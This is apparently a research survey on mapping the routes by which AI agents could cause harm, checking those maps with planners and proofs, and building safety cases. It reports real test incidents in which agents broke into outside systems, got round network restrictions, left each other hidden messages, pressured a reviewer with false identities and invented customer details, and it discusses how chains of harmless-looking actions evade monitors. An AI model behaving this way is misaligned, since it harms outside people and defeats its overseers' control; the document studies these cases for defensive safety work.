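It may be better to describe the assistant's account than its commands. The operating system and the firewall limit which files the account can read or change and which servers it can contact. The analyst can assume that the assistant will do anything these limits allow, which covers commands that nobody has thought of. The description also has to include any program that automatically runs a file the assistant can edit, because the assistant can in effect use that program's permissions too.

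### Language models as writers of descriptions

In 2024, language models were poor at turning English into PDDL. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) gave models a domain file and an English description of a puzzle, and asked them to write the problem file. The puzzles involved stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, and a planner could solve 94.4% of its problems, but only 24.8% matched the English description. The best model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with extra training on the task, reached 34.2%.

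To check each file's meaning, Zuo and colleagues converted the file into a graph of objects and facts, added any facts that the goal implied, and tested whether renaming the objects could make the graph match that of a correct file. Many files failed because the models added object types that the domain didn't have, which they probably learned to do from published examples. The low scores are therefore partly due to formatting mistakes.

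*Toward Safe LLM Agents* still relies on these figures when it calls specification the bottleneck, but newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested three models on about 60 problems in each setting. The models had up to three attempts at each problem, with feedback in between. In each cell, the first figure is the result without a worked example in the prompt, and the second is the result with one:

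| Problems | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From *Planetarium*, same meaning | 27% / 42% | 93% / 98% | 100% / 100% |
| Similar puzzles from another collection, same meaning | 84% / 71% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Problems with time or quantities, exact match | 0% / 7% | 7% / 13% | 25% / 22% |

The last row uses a stricter test, which can reject a file that differs from the reference but describes the same task. The models rarely reproduced the reference file, but this result doesn't measure how often they were wrong.

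Even the perfect scores cover only the easier part of the work. The models received a correct domain file, so they never had to decide what actions exist or what each one does. The English descriptions were also close in wording to the PDDL and more thorough than any document describing a real office.

Rosa and colleagues accepted a file only if a planner could solve the problem in it. That makes sense for a robot's task, but when an analyst is looking for leaks, a correct description of a safe office has no plan to find. The same loop would reject that description and send it back to the model for repair. Rosa and colleagues also used a language model as a critic to compare each file with the English text. In a sample of 24 files, the critic's verdict matched a human reviewer's on 13, and it accepted three files that were wrong, so it can't replace a person who knows the office.

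Language models do worse when they have to describe the actions themselves. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 models on describing 205 systems in TLA+, a language engineers use to describe how a system can change from one state to the next so that a model checker can search it. The best results were 26.6% for valid syntax and 8.6% for passing the model checker.

*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 111 systems. Claude Opus 4.8 got 28% right and GPT-5 got 9%. These scores understate the models' skill, because in 78 of the tasks an answer could pass only if it used particular names that the model had never seen. One task, for example, required a rule called "BarrierProperty", but the description didn't mention this name, so a correct answer that called the rule something else would fail.

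Models may find it easier to start from code, which is more precise than English. *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026) asked models to turn Python programs into TLA+ descriptions. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, produced a description that ran on the first attempt in 51.75% of cases. This is weak evidence about what current models can do with the code of an agent's tools, because a description that runs may still be wrong and DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024.

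### A clean verdict from a wrong description

If a description gives the assistant a tool it doesn't have, the planner may find an impossible route, but a person who reads the route can notice the mistake and reject it. A mistake that removes a route is harder to notice because the route never appears in the planner's output.

Suppose a model writes the leak's problem file and gives the goal as "report sent", a fact that the domain file declares but no action makes true. The planner will find no plan, and it can supply a valid certificate that none exists. The planner and the checker will both have worked correctly, but on an outcome other than the leak.

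Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found similar problems in programs with machine-checked proofs. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method for writing programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for a standard set of coding tasks. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% stated no condition that the result had to meet, and only 1.9% had a proof that referred to a definition in the task's specification. The prompt, copied from the original method, didn't ask for such conditions. A condition can be useful without referring to a separate specification, so the share of meaningful proofs may be higher than 1.9%.

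They then tested their own system, which ties every proof to a specification. On two sets of tasks, 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. In one of their examples of how this can happen, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result that isn't negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

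Analysts can test a specification with answers they know are wrong, which would immediately expose the flaw in this one. Similarly, they can test a map of routes by describing an office with a known leak and checking that the planner finds it. In the "report sent" example, the planner would miss the leak, showing that the description contains a mistake. This test catches errors in the parts of the description that the known leak passes through, but it can't reveal an action the analyst has never heard of.

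### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Formal proofs used to take so much work that few people would have attempted one for an ordinary office. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that they now take far less. Working with a company called Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

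The proofs start from fuzz tests, programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any make it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that 239 of these programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a model of a particular type of chip running Linux.

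This is strong evidence that the effort of producing proofs no longer has to prevent people from checking an agent's tools. But software libraries are unusually easy to describe, because the compiled code already defines exactly what the program does, and "it doesn't crash" means much the same for every library. An office is harder to describe because nothing defines exactly what its staff will do, and "no confidential text reaches the wrong person" means something different in every office.

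Models can also find bugs while they write a formal description. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a report by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Cherny asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the code of a toolkit for building agents, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome the result but say it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. They think that now proofs are easier to produce, the main difficulty is choosing the right model, assumptions and specification.

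Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, adds that people have to state a property before they can verify it, and that a correct design doesn't guarantee correct code. An operator could therefore prove that the office assistant's planned permissions are safe and still deploy the assistant with different ones.

### Searching the real system

An agent can also look for routes in the environment itself, without a written description. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a separate copy of the platform that contained no real data. The institute's staff assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data. They tried three methods:

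| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| A model reads the source code | the most reports of serious flaws, but many were minor or unusable |
| An agent explores the running system by itself | found an unknown five-step route to other users' data |
| A security researcher directs a model and approves each action | found the same weakness |

One model found the five-step route for less than £150 in computing costs. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but considered it unintuitive and unlikely to come up in a routine review. If the engineers had described the platform from memory, they could easily have left out one of the five steps, and a search of that description would have missed the route.

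Reading the source code at first seemed to need the least effort, but it took the most human time. Some of the reported flaws were deliberate compromises, and safeguards elsewhere in the code already dealt with others. Only experienced engineers could tell which reports mattered, and they would have to make the same judgements to turn the code into a description for a planner.

The exercise also tested AISI's alerting systems. A basic commercial system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it. An analyst who had listed the basic system as a working safeguard would have had to correct the description of the environment.

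Like any test, this exercise couldn't rule out remaining routes, and AISI expects that using more computing power could uncover further problems. Exploration and planning therefore work best together, with agents looking for missing facts and a planner checking every combination of the facts people have recorded.

### When the map goes out of date

A map can be accurate on the day the agent starts work and wrong a week later. Whether an earlier finding of "no route" still holds depends on what has changed:

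| Change | Does the earlier result still hold? |
|---|---|
| The office removes a tool | yes, because the agent has fewer actions |
| The office removes a permission | yes, unless some action becomes possible only without it |
| The office adds a tool or permission | search again |
| Somebody discovers a flaw in an installed program | search again, unless the description already assumed such a flaw |
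| A new file or message arrives | yes, if the description allowed for its contents |
| The office switches to a new model | yes, if the description left out nothing merely because it seemed too hard for the old one |

A single new tool can affect many routes. Adding a 33rd tool to a server with 32 creates 64 new ordered pairs in which one tool might supply something the other needs, and each pair could complete a route that was missing a step.

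A newly found software flaw can add a route to the map even if the office's systems haven't changed. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities that its models had helped to find in 680 open-source projects, and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities. An operator whose assistant relies on one of these projects may have to add a route months before a patch is available.

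The last row of the table is easy to overlook. An analyst might leave out a five-step attack because the office's current model can't carry it out. AISI plans to repeat its exercise as models improve, and an operator should review such omissions whenever the model changes.

A fixed schedule, such as a new map every quarter, would therefore be too slow for an office that adds tools every week. It makes more sense to update the description and repeat the search before each change to tools or permissions, and as soon as somebody reports a relevant flaw. The search may take only seconds, but keeping the description accurate takes longer. Proofs about the tools' code also need upkeep because even a small change to a program can break its proof, as *formal verification goes mainstream 2026* notes.

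Operators can reduce this work by describing the environment more cautiously. The description "the confidential file contains no addresses" may become false the next time somebody edits the file, while "any file may contain an address" will stay true for years. The cautious description produces more false alarms, but the office won't have to repeat the search every time it receives an email.

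## How often do attackers and agents take routes that the map lacks?

In a two-day exercise, attackers took full control of 40 machines, of which MulVAL, a tool that builds logical attack graphs, had predicted only six. Sommestad and Sandström (2015) reported this result in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*. They knew of no earlier test of such a tool against real attacks. The evidence on AI agents is much thinner and comes mainly from one study of simulated customer service and from three organisations whose agents acted outside their tests in 2026.

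### Two days of attacks on 199 machines

Sommestad and Sandström used virtual machines to build the networks of eight fictitious organisations. Some networks had only a few computers, while others had several sections separated by firewalls. The machines ran ordinary Windows and Linux software, and some had gone a decade without an update. Scripts based on the computer records of 17 real people simulated the office staff, except that the simulated staff opened every attachment and clicked every link.

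MulVAL's data on the layout of the networks came from the files used to build them, so it was more accurate than most companies could manage. The list of software flaws came from Nexpose, a commercial vulnerability scanner. From this information, MulVAL found 495,360 attack paths.

One team of attackers came from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the other from the Swedish armed forces. They had to find secret keys hidden somewhere in the networks, using only publicly available tools. Between noon on a Tuesday in November 2012 and noon on the Thursday, they logged 134 attempts to break into machines. Every success gave them administrator rights, so the fair comparison is with MulVAL's predictions about administrator rights:

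| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Taken over | Not taken over | Share taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 | 85 | 29% |

The attackers were more than three times as likely to take over an "impossible" machine as a "possible" one. If an administrator had picked 80 machines at random to repair first, about 16 of them would have been among the 40 that the attackers took over, compared with six of MulVAL's 80.

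The 74 machines in the first row are weaker evidence against the tool than the 34 in the second. A machine that survived two days may still have had a route to it, and the teams sometimes scanned a machine and found no attack worth trying. But one successful attack proves that the tool was wrong to call an attack "impossible".

### Why MulVAL missed 34 machines

On all 34 machines, the attackers used a flaw that Nexpose had not reported. They compromised 24 of the 40 machines through one Windows flaw, known since 2008, so that flaw must account for at least 18 of the 34 errors.

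MulVAL also had a rule that was wrong for these flaws. It assumed that an attacker who exploits a flaw from another machine gains only limited rights, and needs a second flaw or a stolen account to become an administrator. The seven flaws that the scanner missed can all give administrator rights in one step. Sommestad and Sandström corrected the two mistakes one after the other:

| Description given to MulVAL | Correct predictions for the 40 machines |
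|---|---|
| Original scan | 6 |
| Scan with the missed flaws added | 13 |
| Missed flaws added and their effects corrected | 40 |

Even with a perfect scanner, the map would therefore have left out 27 machines. The wrong rule probably also explains why the "possible" machines were taken over less often than the "impossible" ones. MulVAL labelled a machine "possible" only if an attacker could take it over in stages, and the teams had quicker attacks elsewhere.

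Suppose we add the missed flaws and use a more cautious rule, counting a machine as at risk whenever an attacker could run any program on it, with whatever rights. MulVAL then flags all 40 machines, but also most of the 159 that nobody took over. That map would be little help in deciding what to repair first, but we could trust it far more when it rules out an attack.

### How far the result carries over

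The percentages shouldn't be applied to today's tools. They come from one exercise in 2012, with one scanner and the MulVAL rules of that time, on networks deliberately made easier to attack than a normal company's. Many of the 34 errors also stem from the same Windows flaw, so a network without it might have produced a quite different ratio.

Sommestad and Sandström considered several other objections. One is that the attackers chose their own targets instead of trying machines at random. But this should have made MulVAL's predictions look better, because skilled attackers look for known flaws within reach, much as MulVAL does. Another is that the exercise tested the scanner rather than MulVAL. Sommestad and Sandström reply that supporters of attack graphs recommend the graphs because scanners can supply the facts automatically, and they cite an earlier study in which scanners found only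 about half of the flaws in a network.

The same failure could occur in other tools, because predicting that an attack is impossible requires every relevant fact and rule to be right, whereas one correct path is enough to predict that it is possible. MulVAL's reasoning was sound, since it predicted every success once it had the right facts and effects. Scanners for AI agents' tools also miss things, as the comparison of SCAN-MCP with a rival scanner showed.

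### Agents that break a rule the check can't see

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when a check blocks a forbidden action. It uses τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. The agent must follow written rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order.

They tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 165 tasks. Each model did every task three times in each of three set-ups, which makes 2,970 runs. In the strictest set-up, the same model also acted as a verifier, comparing each proposed action with the rules and sending forbidden ones back for revision. The table gives the share of tasks completed, and the share completed without breaking a rule:

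| Model and tasks | No check: completed | No check: completed safely | With check: completed | With check: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Blocking worked best with GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where the verifier stopped 94.1% of the forbidden actions it had a chance to stop. The agent still completed almost no tasks safely. Scores were as low or lower without blocking, so blocking didn't cause the low scores.

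*Toward Safe LLM Agents* explains the result by saying that the agents "found other unsafe routes", which is only part of the explanation Sah and colleagues give. After nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a permitted alternative and looped or stalled. The unsafe route they describe most often is inventing information. In one run without the check, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent made up a name and postcode, and the simulated shop accepted them.

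About 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's runs in the shop contained an invented identifier, so the 94.1% blocking figure is very unlikely to include these violations. The verifier was poorly placed to catch them because its instructions told it to approve any search for a customer's account, and it had no reliable way to determine where a name or number had come from. A map with only the fact "identity checked" would have the same gap. It would also need the fact "the customer supplied these details" to distinguish a real check from a fake one. Sah and colleagues suggest having a program reject any identifier that hasn't appeared earlier in the session.

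This is one study of two models far weaker than current ones, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no replication of it. Nguyen's *VerAct* reports a much better result with a check that uses formal rules instead of a language model's judgement. Across 28,080 runs with four models, agents completed 80.1% of tasks and broke no constraints. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the formal check.

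### Three disclosures from the summer of 2026

In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or systems. All three were measuring how well models could break into practice targets, and had switched off or reduced the usual safeguards against misuse.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a comparison of seven models on two simulated networks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through past test runs in which Claude models had to find hidden text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concerns agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while working on a difficult set of tasks called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents'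 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted the agents involved.

| Organisation | Runs or agents | What went wrong | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 122 runs | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs | open on purpose |
| Anthropic | 141,006 runs reviewed | three incidents in six runs | open by mistake |
| OpenAI | tens of thousands of agents | about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack | restricted, but the agents got round the restrictions |

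AISI found no evidence that its incident caused real harm. In Anthropic's three incidents, the models gained access to three organisations' systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and that Meta's models had also broken into real systems during testing.

These counts can't be combined into a general rate. AISI's share is about one run in 12 and Anthropic's about one in 23,500, but only AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. OpenAI's 700 agents didn't decide independently, because those that found the message board usually joined in what the others were doing. The rate also depends heavily on the set-up. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software of its public product, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure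 fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. An office assistant with ordinary safeguards would probably do such things far less often, but we can't estimate how much less from these incidents.

None of the three posts mentions a map of routes drawn beforehand, so it is a matter of judgement whether such a map would have included the routes the agents took. The answer differs from case to case.

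### Routes missing from the description

A route can be missing from the map because a recorded fact is false, because nobody knows about a flaw, because an action has the wrong effect in the model, or because the analyst has left out a person or another agent. In the Swedish exercise, the list of flaws was incomplete and the model had wrong effects for actions. Anthropic's incidents began with a recorded fact that was false.

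Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, wrongly believed that the test machines had no internet access, and the models' instructions said so too. A map based on the intended design would have shown no route to any real company. A simple connection test would have corrected the map. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on the configuration as its only layer of defence. It now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

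Even the correct network settings might not have prevented one incident. A model published a harmful software package on a public site, and a security company's scanner automatically installed it, which gave the model a way into that company. The model had no prior information that the company existed. An analyst could hardly have listed the scanner by name in advance, but could have cautiously assumed that anything an agent publishes may run on any system in the world.

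OpenAI had tested its restrictions before the incident, but the agents got past them by combining previously unknown flaws in a service that let them install software. A map of known flaws would not have included this route. However, the agents were connected to the service, which was connected to the internet. If an analyst had added a made-up action for an undiscovered flaw, as Harp and colleagues proposed for planners, the search would have found a way out through the service. The same assumption would flag almost any shared service, so operators would have to decide which warnings justify stronger isolation.

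The agents' cooperation is harder to put on a map. OpenAI intended them to work separately, but they used the shared service to leave one another messages. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own task. AISI saw a smaller case of this, in which later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

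Separate maps for each agent omit any route that one agent starts and another finishes. Suppose one office assistant can read confidential files but can't send email, and a second can send email but can't read those files. Neither can leak the files alone, but if both can edit a shared calendar, the first can leave the text there for the second to send. The map therefore has to cover all the agents together, along with anything that one run can leave for the next.

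### Routes that people knew about

AISI itself had opened the internet connection to let agents download tools, so any map of the test would have included it. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. The problem with the connection was therefore an outdated judgement about likelihood, which a longer list of routes would not have corrected.

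AISI didn't expect agents to use the connection to deceive real people. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. A map that ended at the edge of AISI's own systems would have left the reviewer out. If the analyst had included the reviewer as someone who might accept or reject the code, they would have found the route and then had to decide whether to rely on a stranger's good judgement.

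OpenAI had learned part of the route before the attack on Hugging Face began. In late May, a team at the company saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, after the service had failed, security staff blocked one weakness, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response didn't know how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed. A map could have helped at this point only if the first team had added what it saw and the people restarting the tests had checked the map.

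Estimates of likelihood are especially unreliable when an agent can't finish its task in the permitted way. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. In several of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Two of Anthropic's three incidents began after a model had trouble reaching its intended target.

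Closing one route can therefore make another more likely. Jha and colleagues' intruder changed plans when the defenders began to watch a connection, and an agent under pressure to finish a task may also change its route, without any hostile aim. If the office removes the assistant's address look-up but still asks it to write to clients, the assistant has a new reason to search old files for addresses. An operator who had ruled out that route as unlikely would have to reconsider it after making the change, or give the assistant an easy way to report that it can't do the job.

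## Can a map of routes support a safety case for deploying an agent?

A map of routes can support a safety case, but how much depends on what the operator wants to claim. An incomplete map can still reveal ways for harm to occur and show which of them a safeguard blocks, but only a complete map can show that no route is left. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) emphasises that a safety case always concerns a system in a particular context. For an agent, much of that context is the environment the map describes.

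### The parts of a safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a common notation with three main parts. A *claim* is a statement about the world, such as "the assistant can't reach the payroll folder". *Evidence* is whatever supports a claim directly, such as a test result, a proof or an expert's opinion. An *argument* is an explanation of why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim.

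Many arguments split a claim into parts or replace it with one that is easier to test. For example, a developer may replace "the model can't find security flaws" with "the model failed these test tasks". Splitting a claim requires a *side-claim* that the parts cover the whole, and replacing it requires a side-claim that the test resembles the real task. A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail.

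A small safety case for the office assistant could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | the assistant will not send confidential text outside the office in the next three months |
| Argument | every leak needs a route, so it is enough to show that there is none |
| Claim 1 | the description includes every action and fact that matters |
| Claim 2 | no route in the description leads to a leak |
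| Claim 3 | the assistant's real permissions match the description |
| Evidence for claim 1 | scans of the office's systems, interviews with staff |
| Evidence for claim 2 | a planner's certificate that no plan exists |
| Evidence for claim 3 | settings read from the live system, attempts to break the limits |
| Defeater of claim 1 | the confidential file contains a customer's address |

The certificate supports only claim 2, so an address in the file would undermine the top claim without invalidating the certificate.

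Goemans and colleagues distinguish several reasons a developer can give for a system's safety. The system may be unable to do harm even without safeguards (*inability*), unable to do harm because of its safeguards (*control*), or able to do harm but reliably doesn't (*trustworthiness*). A map is most useful in a control argument. For example, if the office removes the look-up and the description is right, the assistant can't leak the file, however capable or badly behaved it is.

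### Three uses of a map

An operator can use a map to find ways for harm to occur, to show that a safeguard cuts particular routes, or to show that no route is left. Each use needs premises that the map itself can't establish:

| Use | Extra premises | If the map lacks a route |
|---|---|---|
| Find ways for harm to occur | the routes found are possible in the real system | one danger goes unnoticed, but the others are still worth fixing |
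| Show that a safeguard cuts named routes | the safeguard works as described, stays in place, and the agent can't switch it off | the result for the named routes still holds |
| Show that no route is left | the search was exhaustive; the description covers every relevant action, fact, person and agent, and is up to date; the list of unsafe outcomes is complete | the conclusion may be false |

When the map is used to find dangers, the premise is easy to test because someone can try the route on an isolated copy of the system, as Lv and colleagues did with their coding agents. A single confirmed route is also a powerful defeater, because it refutes the claim that none exists.

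Showing that a safeguard cuts a route takes two tests. Suppose the office adds an approval step to prevent leaks. An analyst can search the map with and without the step to check that it removes the routes it should. Somebody then has to try to send an unapproved message through the real mail server. Anthropic's summer incidents show why the second test matters, since its staff wrongly believed that the test machines had no internet access. An analyst who calculates the smallest set of measures that cuts every route also needs this test, because the result holds only if each measure works.

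Certificates can settle whether the search was exhaustive, but no comparable proof exists that the description of the system is complete. In the Swedish exercise, the attackers gained control of 34 of the 119 machines that the attack-graph tool had ruled out. An operator can still gather evidence of completeness by planting a known leak in the description, letting an agent explore the real system, or comparing the map with a list from another source. If none of these checks finds a missing route, the claim that the description is complete becomes more credible but remains unproved.

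Goemans and colleagues handle this gap sensibly by treating the completeness of any breakdown as a side-claim that needs its own evidence. They also separate familiar kinds of cyberattack, which people can list and test, from novel ones, which may be impossible to foresee. They ask for evidence that the developer will watch for novel attacks, revise the safety case when one appears, and respond effectively.

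The office could do the same with leaks that its description doesn't cover. It would have to show that it could notice such a leak and stop the assistant. This is weaker protection than a closed route, because the office can prevent a second leak but can't recall the text that has already gone out.

The list of unsafe outcomes also has to be complete. A map of routes to a leak won't show that the assistant can delete the company's accounts. Even if the office maps every outcome separately and finds each risk acceptable, it also has to consider whether the total risk is acceptable.

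### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that it couldn't cause severe harm by *scheming* (covertly pursuing aims that its developers don't share). They said a model would need both *stealth* (the ability to evade oversight) at the level of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness* (an understanding of what it is and how people are using and monitoring it) to do so. Their tests suggested that the model didn't have both. However good the tests were, the argument would fail if even one route to severe harm didn't require both abilities.

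*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people led by Stephen Barrett looked for such pathways. They give three reasons for doing so. First, the analysis can show whether a model could plausibly cause severe harm, in which case a reviewer should demand stronger evidence of safety. Second, it lets a reviewer test whether the developer's account of the danger is complete, in this case by looking for harm that requires neither ability. Third, it identifies the systems whose failure could contribute to harm, so the reviewer can check that someone protects them.

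The reviewers describe three scenarios in which an employee makes a mistake that opens the way to harm:

| Scenario | What happens | Abilities the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Badly isolated test | a researcher gives an agent a privileged account and open internet access, and it sends credentials outside | hacking, long-range planning |
| Coding assistant | a colleague approves a risky change of settings, and cloud services fail when demand rises | writing code |
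| Search for software flaws | an engineer rushes through a patch that contains a new flaw, and outsiders exploit it | hacking, writing code |

Stealth and situational awareness would help the agent in all three scenarios, but it doesn't need either. These dangers would therefore remain even if DeepMind's tests were entirely correct.

The reviewers also cite accidents that didn't involve AI. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Neither accident required anyone to hide anything. CrowdStrike is the better example, because the reviewers count only financial losses above $1 billion as severe, and Knight Capital lost less than half that.

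In another pathway, a misaligned agent gains privileged access by combining harmless-looking actions, such as reading files, calling services and changing settings. A monitor that checks each action separately may not flag any of them. The office assistant's leak works the same way. The reviewers conclude that an agent might need less stealth than DeepMind assumed, because the software around the model can provide some of it. Their model of the whole system has eleven components, including memory, tools, access controls, monitors and human reviewers, but DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model.

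The reviewers brainstormed pathways as a group, chose four to develop in detail, and judged how plausible each one was. They didn't compute a graph, and DeepMind hadn't published a description of the deployment that they could have searched. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind alone or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

Brainstorming was enough for the reviewers' purpose, because a critic needs only one good counterexample. But nobody has carried out the pathways on Google's systems, so they remain candidates. It is unclear whether Google relied on this safety case when it deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro or published it only as research. If it was only research, many of the gaps the reviewers found would matter less.

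### A trial safety case for a coding agent

Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. They don't include companies that build products with these models, but a company that buys a model usually decides which tools and permissions an agent gets.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) takes the point of view of such a company, an imaginary firm called RobotCorp that makes robots to work alongside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software.

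The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. "Unacceptable" means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The three months refer to the agent's work, while the harm may occur at any time during the life of the products. Barrett and colleagues divide the allowed probability by the cause of the harm:

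| Cause | Allowed probability |
|---|---|
| A person with malicious intent | 1 in 20,000 |
| A mistake by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

This safety case leaves malice and mistakes to separate cases and divides scheming into two pathways. The agent could put harmful code into the robots or act directly on RobotCorp's systems, for instance by diverting money to pay for computing power. The limit for the robot code alone is 1 in 40,000, which is already the whole allowance for scheming. The pathway through the company's systems doesn't have a numerical limit yet, so the limits don't currently establish the top claim.

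Physical limits restrict what the robots can do regardless of their software, and a review process is meant to catch harmful code before it enters the product. Part of this review examines the agent's whole history of changes, because an agent could spread an attack over several changes that each look harmless. Barrett and colleagues propose to test this check with planted attacks spread over two to five changes. They say it has no standard precedent, so they can't yet say how well it should perform.

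The argument also includes a version of DeepMind's inability case, which Barrett and colleagues intend to remove because they found it a poor fit for a customer. It relied on Google's oversight, which RobotCorp doesn't get with the model, and it addressed harm on the scale of billions of dollars. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to give customers a list of possible failures and pathways to harm, as suppliers do in other safety-critical industries. A customer could combine this list with a description of its own tools and permissions, which the developer can't know.

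This team listed pathways through analysis and discussion, again without computing a graph, and then brainstormed defeaters. When the members compared their work with British guidance on human insiders, they found they hadn't considered an agent that influences employees or helps an outsider reach the company's systems. They had assigned misuse to another safety case, but said that in a real project the omission might mean they had chosen the wrong pathways to focus on. Four people had worked on the trial for 12 weeks, with support from two specialists, so time and expertise don't guarantee a complete list.

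The evidence for the new safeguards doesn't exist yet, so Barrett and colleagues changed the decision their case is meant to support. RobotCorp's managers would now decide whether to pay for developing the safeguards and gathering the evidence, and would decide about deployment later. The 1 in 10,000 figure is a target, and the trial provides no estimate of how likely harm is.

### Turning routes into probabilities

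Adding the probabilities of different pathways is safer than it may look. Let *H*₁, …, *H*ₙ be the events in which harm occurs through each pathway. Then

*P*(*H*₁ or … or *H*ₙ) ≤ *P*(*H*₁) + … + *P*(*H*ₙ).

This inequality holds whether or not the pathways are independent. If two of them overlap, the sum counts some harm twice, which makes the estimate too high. Omitting a pathway is the more dangerous error because it can make the estimate too low.

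Barrett and colleagues require every harmful scenario to belong to exactly one branch of their argument, and they assign scenarios with several causes to the branch of the dominant cause. They acknowledge that they haven't tested this rule on mixed pathways. Suppose an outsider plants a misleading comment in some public code, and the coding agent makes a mistake because of it. The people assessing malice and the people assessing mistakes might each assume the other group has included this scenario. If both leave it out, the sum across branches is too low.

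Multiplying the probabilities of steps along a route is riskier because, as with ATAG's scores, each step's chance may depend on the steps before it. For two steps *A* and *B*,

*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*).

Suppose a filter and a person both check the office assistant's messages, and each misses 1 in 100 of those that contain confidential text. The chance that such a message gets past both depends on how their mistakes are related:

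| Relationship between the two checks | Chance that both miss the text |
|---|---|
| They make mistakes independently | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half of each check's mistakes come from the same messages | about 1 in 200 |
| They always miss the same messages | 1 in 100 |

The middle row is quite realistic, because a message that paraphrases a confidential contract without naming the client could easily fool both the filter and a person in a hurry. The office would then have about 50 times as many leaks as it expected. If it knows nothing about how the two checks' mistakes are related, it can only be sure that using both is no worse than using the better one alone.

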